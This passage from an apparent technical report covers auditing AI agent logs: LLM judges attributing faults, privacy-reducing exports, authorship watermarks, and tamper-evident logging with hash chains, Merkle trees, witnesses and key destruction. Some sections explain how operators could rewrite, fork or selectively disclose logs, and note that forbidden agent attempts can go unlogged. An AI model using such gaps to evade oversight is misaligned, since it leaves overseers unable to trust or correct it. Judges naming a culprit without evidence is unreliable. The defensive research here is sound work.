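Decision content here means only the reference the component selected and its type, not the agent's reasoning. Provenance is the registry that links each reference to a record, plus any documents the agent retrieved. Identity covers which component acted, which tool it used and the type of event.

The score of zero without decision content is partly a result of the experiment's design. Removing those fields made the two runs in each pair identical, so a judge that gave the same answer to both could be right about one at most. The best possible guessing would still have averaged 50 per cent. The judges scored zero because they nearly always chose the later step at which the reference took effect. In a small pilot with another kind of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly located 92 per cent of 25 faults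 with the full log and none without decision content.

The row without tool inputs and state changes is more encouraging for privacy, because four of the five judges were at least as accurate without those fields as with the full log. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can distract a judge from the origin of the failure. Much of B's data is in fields like these, so a failure could sometimes be easier to diagnose from a log that exposes less of B's data.

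A reduced log can also lead judges to make confident but unsupported accusations. When two different origins left identical logs, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the judges were instructed to say so. When these logs still contained a lot of detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. None of the five models made this mistake when the logs were visibly sparse.

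Asking the judges to rule out other origins before answering reduced the rates for the first three models to 0, 13.9 and 38.9 per cent. The instruction had no effect on the other two, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to decline questions it could have answered. A firm that lets a model investigate complaints should test the model on logs with no unique answer before letting it name an employee.

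Zhu and Pu also ran their five judges on 218 of the TraceElephant failures, which arose naturally. Step accuracy was 9.6 to 24.3 per cent, far below the scores on planted faults, and component accuracy was 16.1 to 41.7 per cent. Redacting the content reduced both to zero. GPT-4o scored higher in the original paper, but Zhu and Pu shortened each input to 3,000 characters and used a different procedure, so the difference does not show that the newer models are worse. The low scores do suggest that near-perfect results on planted faults are a poor guide to how often a judge would find an ordinary one.

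### When only the text survives

Sometimes no log is available. An employee may copy an agent's answer into a report, or a company may receive text from another company's agents without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides evidence of authorship in the text itself.

Each agent has its own secret key. While the agent writes, the software uses the key to make some words slightly more likely than others, in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor with a registry of the keys later moves a window along the text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes. In texts by four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. Replacing names and e-mail addresses with placeholders made little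 difference in most settings.

A test on Who&When shows that knowing who wrote a passage is not enough to find a fault. When the researchers removed the agents' names, judges without the hidden patterns identified the responsible agent in 0 to 4.2 per cent of runs. Judges with the patterns identified it in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 33.1 to 54.2 per cent when the names were present. Tracing recovered about half of the accuracy lost by removing the names. It helped much less in finding the decisive step. For the all-at-once method, step accuracy was 10.7 per cent with tracing and 9.7 per cent without.

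These comparisons deserve some caution. The paper's scores for ordinary, undamaged logs match those Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-4o to the second decimal place, but its appendix names a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the judge. If the baseline and the new method used different judges, part of the difference in their scores may come from the judges rather than from tracing.

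The method also depends on every agent's operator installing it in advance and on someone keeping the registry safe. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points. Nian and colleagues do not claim to defend against someone who deliberately forges or removes a pattern. Even a perfect result would show only that the van firm's assistant wrote the e-mail, which nobody disputes. It would not show which customer the assistant looked up or what the account manager saw.

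### How small a useful log can be

The two main experiments on reduced logs seem to conflict on whether a judge needs inputs. TraceElephant's judge did much worse without them, while Zhu and Pu's judges still did well without tool inputs. The results probably differ because Zhu and Pu knew in advance that every main fault would be a wrong reference, so they could put the necessary evidence in a few fields. Natural failures also include misread web pages and poor plans, and nobody can list in advance all the fields that would reveal them.

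A small record may be enough to locate faults that a firm can foresee. It should identify the component that acted at each step, the record or option it chose, where that choice came from, and the expected and actual results. The van firm, for example, could log that the request concerned customer 2c9, that a surname search returned 2c9 and 7f3, and that the assistant chose 7f3 and used it for the lookup. These entries would locate the fault without including B's name, debts or diagnosis. Xu and colleagues tested whether such traces, reduced to protect privacy, are also good enough for repairing an agent.

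Times, tool names and statuses alone are a poor basis for blaming anyone. Unforeseen faults give the firm a stronger reason to keep inputs and outputs in the separate store described earlier, and to open them only when the small record does not explain a complaint.

All these benchmarks use public or synthetic tasks instead of an office's real customer files, and they involve people very little. The labels refer to agents or software components, and TelemetrySuffBench's nine components include an automated guard rail but no human approver. The results therefore cannot show whether a judge would divide responsibility fairly between the assistant and the account manager. Human overrides would also make scoring harder. A person who stops an agent halfway may cause the task to fail while preventing something worse, and a benchmark that counts only finished tasks would label that intervention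 the decisive error.

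## Experiments on removing personal data from logs

If the van firm asks the assistant's provider to find out why the assistant sent the wrong figures, it has to decide how much of the log to hand over. The provider's engineers do not need to know who B is or that B has cancer. Xu and colleagues planted much the same fault in their test workflows. They measured what different versions of a log reveal and whether a program can still use them to repair the workflow. They call each version an export. The full log stays with the firm, so an export protects B from the provider but not from a curious colleague.

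### Five ways to reduce the van firm's log

Pattern-based redaction searches for strings with a recognisable format, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and replaces each with a placeholder. Engineers often call it regex redaction because they write the patterns as regular expressions. In the van firm's log, it would hide A's e-mail address and B's account number, the two values an automatic check would compare. It would miss B's name and the words "cancer treatment", because neither has a fixed format.

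Field removal, or schema redaction, deletes whole fields such as "account number" and "note", whatever they contain. This would remove B's diagnosis from entry 3, but also the evidence that the assistant looked up the wrong account. The user's message and the draft are free text, so the provider could still read about the account manager's son and B's balance.

A metadata-only export would show 23 returned rows and a status column showing only successes. An export with comparison facts would also include the line "record owner does not match request".

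An execution-scoped pseudonym is a token that replaces an identity consistently within one run and changes in the next. The firm's software would replace A's name, e-mail address and account number with "2c9", and B's with "7f3". The provider would see that a request about 2c9 led to a lookup of 7f3, and could read the assistant's stated reason for the choice. It would also learn that 7f3 is having cancer treatment, because this method replaces identities and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

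Changing the tokens makes it harder for the provider to assemble a year of A's history. It also separates the mistake from the account manager's attempt the next day to recall the message, because A and B have new tokens by then. The firm would need another link between the two runs, such as the message ID.

### Scoring repair and exposure separately

Xu and colleagues built three workflows that process real files and databases about made-up customers. One converts selected rows of a file to another format, one reconciles customers' totals, and one combines transactions with a second table and writes a report. The researchers planted seven kinds of fault, including incomplete reads, altered amounts and rows from the wrong customer. The main test had 240 runs, 210 faulty and 30 clean, and the researchers exported each run in 15 ways.

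A diagnostic program read each export and chose from a public list of permitted changes to the settings. Separate software applied the change to a copy of the workflow's data, ran everything again and compared the output with a hidden correct answer. This test is more demanding than scoring the diagnosis alone, because a program can identify the right fault and still choose a change that doesn't fix it. However, the list contained a correction for every planted fault, and the van firm would have no such list.

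To measure exposure, another program compared each export with a catalogue of 32 customers. It could undo common encodings and recognise parts of addresses and account numbers. A customer counted as exposed if the program found a full identifier. The customer in the request counted as uniquely identified if they scored higher than every other customer.

In one run, the workflow should have delivered 64 rows about customer A but delivered 16 about customer B. With the raw log, the diagnostic program detected the mismatch and set the filter to "requested customer". The software that applied the change looked up that customer, so the diagnostic program did not need A's name. Comparison facts and pseudonyms led to the same repair. With regex or schema redaction, the program changed nothing and the output still contained B's rows. Both redacted exports also revealed A's identity because a notification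 still contained A's e-mail address in encoded form.

The table shows seven of the 15 exports. The researchers ran Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data, with its default settings.

| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 runs | Customer exposed, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Regex redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
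| Schema redaction | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

A program that did nothing would score 20 in the first column, because 20 of the planted faults left the output correct. Regex and schema redaction each failed in 70 runs. Both hid all 60 faults that involved another customer's rows, and 10 of the 30 with altered amounts. To check those 10 amounts, the program had to find the requested customer's rows in the source file, but redaction had removed the customer's identity.

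### Why redaction made the customer easier to identify

The raw log exposed the requested customer in every run but uniquely identified that customer in only 65 runs. Two other customers also had rows in each workflow, and their identifiers often appeared in full, so they tied with the requested customer for the highest score. Regex redaction removed many of the plain identifiers but missed encoded ones, such as the address in the notification, so the requested customer was often the only one left to match.

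The raw log's score of 65 therefore reflects ties, and exposure is the better measure of how little privacy it offers. Regex redaction reduced exposure from 240 runs to 163, but in many of the remaining runs, a fragment of an identifier was enough to identify one customer in the catalogue.

Something similar could happen at the van firm if its mail tool adds an unsubscribe link containing A's address in encoded form, which a pattern written for ordinary addresses would miss. The firm might not notice, because a weak test can make redaction look effective. When Xu and colleagues used a simpler matching program on the regex exports, it uniquely identified 49 customers instead of 225.

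The zeros for pseudonyms need the same caution, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software to handle the forms of identifier that the matching program searched for. The zeros show that the software covered those forms. Replacing identifiers from a fixed dictionary without handling the encoded forms consistently left 161 of 240 customers uniquely identified. A firm that uses its customer list to clean a log should therefore decode the text first.

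### Which faults metadata can reveal

With metadata alone, the diagnostic program detected 115 of the 120 faults in settings, references, reading and writing, but none of the 60 faults that involved another customer's rows.

This metadata was much richer than a list of times and statuses, and included error messages, the settings for each read, fingerprints of the data, and relations such as whether one stage had fewer rows than the one before. Removing the relations and some summary statistics reduced the number of faults detected from 115 to 75.

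By contrast, the judges in Zhu and Pu's experiment almost never located the origin of a failure from metadata. The two results are compatible because the faults differ. An incomplete read leaves a low row count or a suspicious setting at the stage that needs repair, but the wrong references that Zhu and Pu planted left nothing unusual in the metadata at the step where they entered. The wrong-customer faults in Xu and colleagues' test were similar, and metadata did not reveal them either. At the van firm, someone checking the metadata might notice that a tool had read only half a file, but not that the assistant had guessed between two customers.

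### A different diagnostic program

The comparison facts and the original diagnostic program were designed around the same kinds of fault, which may have made the facts look more useful than they are. Xu and colleagues therefore tested a separately written program that searches the permitted changes and acts only if one plan is clearly best. On 42 other faulty runs, it succeeded every time with the raw log or execution-scoped pseudonyms, 39 times with comparison facts, and 28 times with regex or schema redaction.

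Comparison facts narrowly failed because they lost three repairs, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most two. In all three cases the program took no action. Two involved the wrong delimiter, the character that separates columns in a file. The export contained the resulting error message but not the delimiter setting, so the program could not determine what to change.

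The third case was a wrong-customer fault. According to the facts, the rows before and after filtering were equal in number but had different totals. The program inferred that it had to correct the amounts as well as the customer, and it found two equally good plans. With pseudonyms, the transaction numbers showed that the transactions were entirely different, and the program corrected only the customer.

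These losses show the disadvantage of choosing the comparisons in advance. Pseudonyms leave enough detail for a program to make unplanned comparisons, but an attacker can use this detail too. The researchers did not apply their exposure tests to these 42 runs.

They also tested logs from a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which followed written instructions and called the tools itself. With comparison facts, the original program detected all 36 faults involving another customer's rows. With regex or schema redaction it detected none, although those exports still uniquely identified 113 and 137 of 144 customers, respectively. After schema redaction, the model's explanations, its tool calls and the tools' responses were enough to identify the customer in 127 of 144 runs. A firm that redacts only its database records would leave this text unredacted.

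In another test, a language model classified the fault itself. It was right in 30 of 144 runs with comparison facts and 26 with metadata alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The facts helped a program written to use them, but there is no good evidence yet that they help a language model.

### Counts and links between runs

An attacker who knows how many rows each customer has could uniquely identify the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs. The figure was the same for all 15 exports because each one included the number of rows the customer filter had selected, and removing names does not hide that number.

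The researchers then removed seven counters, including the numbers of rows, bytes and distinct keys, from the export that included comparison facts. The attack no longer matched any customer, and the original program still repaired all 210 faults. The export kept relations between stages, so the program could still detect missing rows without the row counts. The van firm could likewise replace "23 rows returned" with "at least one row returned". The researchers did not test the second diagnostic program on this export, which still contained some counts, including the number of distinct owners.

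An attacker who cannot name a customer may still be able to tell that two logs are about the same customer. Xu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that two logs about the same customer look more alike than two logs about different customers. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Workflow | Comparison facts | Execution-scoped pseudonyms | Pseudonyms that stay the same across runs |
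|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Reconciliation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.659 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

Changing the tokens after each run helped in every workflow, but much less in aggregation than in the others. The exports also contained other clues, such as fingerprints of the data, and the researchers did not establish how much each contributed. Matching logs also shared their input data, so an attacker may have recognised the data instead of the customer. The scores may therefore not apply to an office where a customer's data changes between requests.

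If the van firm sends its provider an export after every complaint, linked logs could together form a profile of one customer even if no single log identifies anyone. Xu and colleagues suggest testing fingerprints calculated with a new secret key for each run, which might reduce this risk.

### Private data in messages between agents

Some firms divide a task among several agents, whose messages to each other also end up in the trace. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much unnecessary personal data these messages contain. The researchers wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and company administration and ran them with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical task came with 29 private fields, but the agents needed only three of them.

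When one agent coordinated another, unnecessary private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2 per cent of traces, in the messages between the agents in 68.8 per cent, and in their shared memory in 46.7 per cent. In 41.7 per cent of traces, such data appeared in the messages or memory but not in the final answer, so an auditor who checked only the answer would have missed it.

The paper calls all of this leakage, even if the data never left the firm. The figures therefore measure unnecessary sharing, not disclosure to outsiders. This sharing matters for logs because a full trace stores every message. On a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, the operating logs contained unnecessary private data in more than 60 per cent of tasks for every model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 85 per cent for logs and 74 per cent for tool inputs. The model sometimes mentioned private data in its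 reasoning without passing it to a tool, and the log kept that reasoning.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less. But with any model, a filter on the final answer would leave the rest of the trace untouched. In a separate set of tasks, such a filter reduced leakage in final answers from 48 to 1 per cent, while leakage in messages and memory stayed at 31 per cent.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that masks private fields before one agent sends them to another or writes them to memory. In 120 tasks, it reduced leakage through messages and memory from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. In most of the additional failures, the agents had a good reason to share the data.

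Filtering at this point keeps private data out of later entries, whereas cleaning an export only removes it from a copy of the log. If the van firm had one agent look up accounts and another write e-mails, the filter could remove the cancer note before the second agent received it, though the log entry for the lookup would still contain it. The prototype also had a list of the fields each task needed, and the van firm would have to draw up its own.

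### How well detectors find personal data in traces

A general detector can work poorly on a trace. In Xu and colleagues' test, Presidio left the customer exposed in 235 of 240 runs, and its comparatively good repair score came partly from identifiers it had failed to remove. Scrubadub, another open-source tool, preserved all 210 repairs but left the customer exposed in every run. The researchers used default settings, and a firm could add patterns for its own account numbers.

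Pattern matching is a poor way to find paraphrased personal data, such as "the customer who is having chemotherapy". El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detectors on 1,000 pieces of agent traces. A search for planted markers and structured identifiers, such as card numbers, found 18 per cent of the private data. A language model acting as judge found 92.6 per cent but wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the harmless pieces. Elsewhere the paper gives the judge's false-alarm rate as 4.8 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain, but this matters little given the large difference in detection.

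*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detecting personal information, found a similar gap. Presidio detected 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A language model that checks a log has to read all the private data in it, so sending the log to another company's model would expose that data to the company. El Yagoubi and colleagues mainly used a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for many firms to run on their own computers. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) warns that checks of full agent traces can be costly. It compares lighter detectors for models' reasoning text, from fixed rules to a language-model judge, and takes their speed into account.

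Even at 92.6 per cent, the judge missed about one piece of private data in fourteen, so some names and diagnoses would almost certainly remain in a long log.

### Keeping the audit evidence while rewriting the rest

A company may also want to hide how its agent works. In *REDACT* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested a system that rewrites traces so that competitors cannot copy a firm's formulas, thresholds and working methods. They did not test it on personal data, but it also has to remove some content while leaving enough for an audit.

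A language model first reads the firm's private instructions and lists what to protect. A person removes duplicates from the list. A language model then rewrites the agent's part of the trace in more general terms, with instructions to preserve the final answer, the order of events and evidence of which tools the agent used.

On 75 specialised tasks, the rewritten traces kept 91.0 to 96.6 per cent of the fields the researchers counted as audit evidence, such as tool names and final answers. They also still contained 29.4 per cent of the items on the protection list. This much leakage may be acceptable for trade secrets if a competitor needs the whole method, but one surviving diagnosis would be enough to harm B.

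Two people rated how useful 50 rewritten traces would be for an audit, and the average was 6.48 out of 10. A score of 5 to 6 meant that a reader could roughly follow the agent but not locate specific errors, and 7 to 8 meant that the main workflow was clear but some details were missing. A trace can therefore keep over 90 per cent of its audit fields and still be of limited use in finding a mistake.

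The system can also add a watermark, so that the owner can tell if someone later trains a model on the traces. Some watermarks consist of an invented action and result. A trace with this kind of watermark is unsuitable as an audit log, because an investigator could mistake the invented action for something the agent did. Even without a watermark, the van firm would have to keep the original, because a generated rewrite is weak evidence of what happened.

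### What a stronger attacker could infer

The matching program in *Where the Evidence Lives* searched for known identifiers. A current language model could also draw inferences from ordinary details and combine them with information from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attack, and the customers in the study were invented, so there was no outside information about them to find.

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from records of the tool calls an agent made for each user. It used 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each, such as citizenship and religious belief.

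| What the attacking model received | Attributes correctly inferred |
|---|---|
| No log | 18.0% |
| Metadata and order of calls | 14.5% |
| The same, with tool inputs | 27.7% |
| All tool calls from one task | 26.3% |
| All tool calls from four linked tasks | 32.8% |

Tool inputs helped the attacker, but metadata did not. Linking tasks helped further, which supports changing pseudonyms between runs. The models recovered a name or other exact identifier in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, but they correctly inferred religious belief in half of the cases. A log can therefore reveal something private about a person even if a search for identifiers finds nothing.

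The study tested no defences, and it was about the agent's users, whereas B is a customer in the records. Its findings still give the van firm a reason to send its provider the comparison facts first, because they contain no free text that someone could use to infer B's illness. If the provider also needs the pseudonymised log, the firm should first remove the note about cancer treatment, which is irrelevant to why the assistant chose the wrong account.

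## Cryptographic designs for integrity, deletion and restricted reading

The van firm's provider receives only an export, while the full log stays at the firm. An administrator there can change an entry that embarrasses the firm, a curious colleague can read about B's illness, and B cannot check whether the firm has deleted anything. Cryptography can reveal later changes to entries, make old entries unreadable and limit who can read the log. It can't force the firm to log everything, and some published designs for agents protect people like B less well than they appear to.

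### Chaining the entries

A hash function H calculates a fingerprint like those described earlier, but without a secret key. SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

A hash chain includes the previous fingerprint in each calculation. If rᵢ is the text of entry i and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

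hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose that after A's complaint an administrator rewrites entry 2, so that the assistant's "probably the one meant" becomes "the user confirmed this customer". The table shows the first four entries with invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Calculation | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, request | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) | 4c1e | 4c1e |
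| 2, model output | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) | 9b07 | e25a |
| 3, account lookup | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) | d3f8 | 71c6 |
| 4, draft | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄) | 05ab | b94d |

If the administrator leaves the original fingerprints in place, anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. But he can also replace them with the new ones, which makes the chain consistent again. Only an older copy of h₄ then reveals the change. Someone who wrote down "05ab" before the complaint can tell that one of the first four entries has changed, but not which one.

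The end of a chain is easier to attack. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted an entry at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Each entry contained the fingerprint of the one before it, so the chain exposed the change at nine positions but not at the last, because no later entry held that entry's fingerprint. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness when someone deletes entries from the end, because nothing records how long the chain should be. In the van firm's run, the entry exposed to this weakness is the last one, which records the sending of the e-mail.

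### Whose signature

A digital signature is a code that the signer calculates from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key. If the harness signs every entry, an administrator can no longer rebuild the chain after an edit unless they have the private key, which they can get if it is stored on a server they manage.

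Who holds the signing key therefore matters. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which the agent can sign each record with its own key. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) proposes that the log's operator sign instead, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. If the van firm runs both the agent and the log, neither arrangement protects B from the firm.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a signature tying the approver to the specific action. If the account manager had signed the draft with a key that only he held, he could not later deny approving it, and the firm could not claim that he had approved a different text.

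*Auditable Agents* grades log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A firm that signs its chain with its own key could claim the highest level and still rewrite the log. The scale would be more useful with a fifth level for evidence that someone outside the firm holds.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

An auditor has to go through every record to check a chain, whereas a Merkle tree lets someone check a single entry without the rest. For four entries, the software calculates a fingerprint for each, a₁ to a₄. It then combines these in pairs, b₁₂ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂) and b₃₄ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄), and combines the two results into a root, H(b₁₂ ‖ b₃₄).

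To prove to B that entry 3 is in the log, the firm sends B the entry, a₄ and b₁₂. B calculates a₃ from the entry, then b₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with a root that the firm published earlier. B never sees A's address or the message about the account manager's son.

An inclusion proof needs one more fingerprint each time the log doubles. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, records, so a proof for a log of a million records consists of 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026) built PunkGo, a logging program for agents on personal computers, and *Right to History* reports a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, for a log of 10,000 entries. Producing that proof took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every fingerprint in the log. This flaw in the prototype, which is not inherent to Merkle trees, also made a test with 100,000 entries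 impractical.

### Missing and false entries

Even with signatures and a Merkle tree, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the harness recorded every event or an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they did not design their recorder to be complete, since an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. They suggest that future versions could run on hardware that lets outsiders verify which software is running. Outsiders could then check that the firm had not replaced the part that intercepts tool calls, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

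Zhang claims that the log is complete, but only for actions within the agent's permissions and its budget of computing resources. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them outside its permissions. PunkGo logged the other 15 and kept no trace of the five, which Zhang counts as a pass. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the log whether an assistant had first tried something forbidden. Zhang mentions logging rejections as a possibility.

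PunkGo also relies on the agent to report the result of each command it runs. PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether the result exists. A chain would likewise preserve a mail tool's report of "success" even if the mail server had rejected the message.

Independent records help with both problems. In the May version of *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, with a shared identifier to connect the records. The service records the request it received rather than relying on the agent's account of what it sent. If the mail server has seven messages from the van firm's assistant and the assistant's log has six, the log is missing an entry. *Mandato* (2026) plans to test its own log this way, by restarting parts of the system during a run and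 comparing the log with the calls that arrived at the tools. The target is 100 per cent, but there are no results yet.

### What a witness adds

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the log's length and latest fingerprint. Suppose the van firm sends these values to an outside auditor at six every evening, and that day's pair is (6, h₆). When A phones the next morning, the firm can no longer delete the entry for the sent e-mail without reducing the count to five, or rewrite entry 2 without changing h₆. However, it could have done either unnoticed during the almost four hours before it sent the pair. The witness also cannot detect the omission if the harness never logged the e-mail.

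By the following week, the log is longer and its latest fingerprint has changed. The firm can then send the witness a consistency proof, a short list of fingerprints from the Merkle tree showing that the new log begins with the old one, unchanged. To check this proof, the witness must also store the tree's root. It never sees the entries' contents, but it learns how many the firm writes each day.

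Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. According to the article, a firm could delete an embarrassing day's records and rebuild the chain, and a witness run by the firm would prove nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the work with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still correct, and the test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* shows part of the same weakness. So far, halo-record's users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

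A dishonest firm could also keep two logs, one for the auditor and one for A, each with a valid chain. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither hash chains nor Merkle trees exposed such a fork. The researchers detected it only by comparing the second log with fingerprints of the first that they had already published on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain together.

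Their recorder publishes one fingerprint per batch of events. Until it does, an intruder or a dishonest operator can rewrite the batch, so smaller batches are safer but cost more. The table assumes one event per second and gives the price of 100,000 events.

| Events per batch | Time before publication | Ethereum's main network | Cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
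| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees, so the prices are rough. A blockchain's advantage is that two parties in a dispute need not have agreed on a witness beforehand. But according to the paper, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and parties who already share an auditor may find a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. A timestamping service would probably suit the van firm, too. Whether it uses a blockchain or a timestamping service, the firm still has to preserve the entries, because without them the published fingerprint proves only that a log existed.

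### Guessing what a fingerprint hides

Many designs log a fingerprint of a private value instead of the value itself. The March version of Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and requires a plain SHA-256 fingerprint of each tool call's parameters. This protects long, unpredictable text but not an account number, because an attacker can try one number after another until a fingerprint matches, as with the balance in the approved e-mail.

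Suppose an attacker's computer tries a million values per second, which is a modest assumption.

| Hidden value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit account number | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| UK mobile number, 07 and nine more digits | 10⁹ | about 17 minutes |
| Random 256-bit key | about 10⁷⁷ | about 10⁷¹ seconds |

A colleague with the firm's customer list would need only a moment, because he would try only the customers on it. Sharif acknowledges that records can contain personal data "even in hashed form" and requires organisations to find these records when someone asks for deletion.

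The keyed fingerprints described earlier prevent this, because the attacker would also have to guess the secret key. Whoever holds the key can still run the attack, so the van firm should not give it to someone who is curious about customers.

A salt is a random value that the software adds to the account number before hashing. Each entry gets a new salt, so the same account number has a different code in every entry and nobody can link entries by comparing codes. If the log stores the salt beside the code, the attacker can include it in each guess and needs only another 100 seconds per entry. The firm should therefore store the salt with the protected content. If the salt is 256 random bits and the firm later destroys it, the remaining code can't be used to guess the account number.

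### Deletion without breaking the chain

If the firm deletes B's diagnosis from entry 3, h₃ and every later fingerprint change, just as they would after tampering. To avoid this, the harness can keep personal data out of the chain. It encrypts the content of entry 3 with a random key used only for B's data and stores the encrypted text elsewhere. The chained entry r₃ then contains only the time, the tool name and similar metadata, and a fingerprint of the encrypted text. When B asks for deletion, the firm takes three steps:

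1. It destroys B's key, so that nobody can read the encrypted text any more.
2. It deletes the encrypted text wherever it can.
3. It adds a tombstone to the end of the log, an entry recording which content it removed, when and why.

Because r₃ has not changed, h₃ to h₆ still match, and so does the witness's copy of h₆.

The fingerprint should be computed from the encrypted text. Zhang suggests this for PunkGo but has not yet built it. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues computes the fingerprint from the readable content, so even after the key is deleted, someone who knows almost everything in an entry could use the fingerprint to test guesses about the rest.

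Their recorder also calculates each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Destroying only an entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the entry's key again. The paper therefore says the operator has to destroy the batch key or re-encrypt it. By the same reasoning, the operator would also have to destroy or replace the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key. Using an independent random key for each person avoids the problem.

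In the March version of Sharif's format, the tombstone replaces the deleted record. It keeps the record's ID, time and link to the previous record, but drops the content. The fingerprint in the next record no longer matches, so the tombstone also has to store the original fingerprint, and the checking software has to accept the break. The van firm could easily hide evidence this way by replacing entry 2 with a tombstone and citing B's right to erasure. The log would still pass the check, and an outsider would see that a record had existed but not whether it concerned B.

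Destroying a key can also hide evidence that B may need for a complaint. The firm should keep the comparison result, "record owner does not match request", in the chained part of entry 3, where it remains readable after B's key is destroyed. Someone outside the team under investigation should also approve each deletion.

The van firm's mistake of putting B's balance in an e-mail to A (entries 4 to 6) makes it hard to choose the right key. A harness that picks the key by recipient would encrypt the e-mail with A's key, so B's debts would remain readable after the firm had destroyed B's key. To prevent this, the harness must track which record each figure came from.

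### Backups, copies and metadata

The main advantage of destroying a key is that it also makes every backup of the encrypted text unreadable, without anyone having to find those backups. The firm must still find and destroy every backup of the key. It must also guard against losing a key by accident, because the evidence encrypted with it would become unreadable.

Destroying the key does not affect copies that people made after decryption. B's figures would still be in A's inbox, in the firm's sent mail folder, and perhaps in an investigator's notes. If the monitoring company received the text before encryption, it has a copy too.

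The chained metadata also remains. Since the row count could still identify B, the firm should leave it out of the chained part. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim that it legally counts as erasure.

### Restricting who can read an entry

Field-level encryption uses a separate key for each kind of field. Staff who monitor the van firm's assistant could read tool names and statuses, and an investigator could also open account numbers. Neither would need the key to the note about cancer treatment.

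The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues can disclose entries individually. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those entries and checks them against the published fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this works only if the audit is cooperative. If a court compels the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read the whole batch.

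Disclosing single entries also lets the operator choose which evidence an auditor sees. The van firm could hand over entry 5, in which the account manager approved the draft, and withhold entry 2, in which the assistant guessed. The proof would still correctly show that entry 5 was genuine. The auditor could see from the numbering that earlier entries existed, and should ask for the other entries in the run before blaming anyone.

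Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Their version of entry 2 would contain the proposed lookup but not the remark about two customers with the same surname. This protects A and B but removes the only stated reason for the choice.

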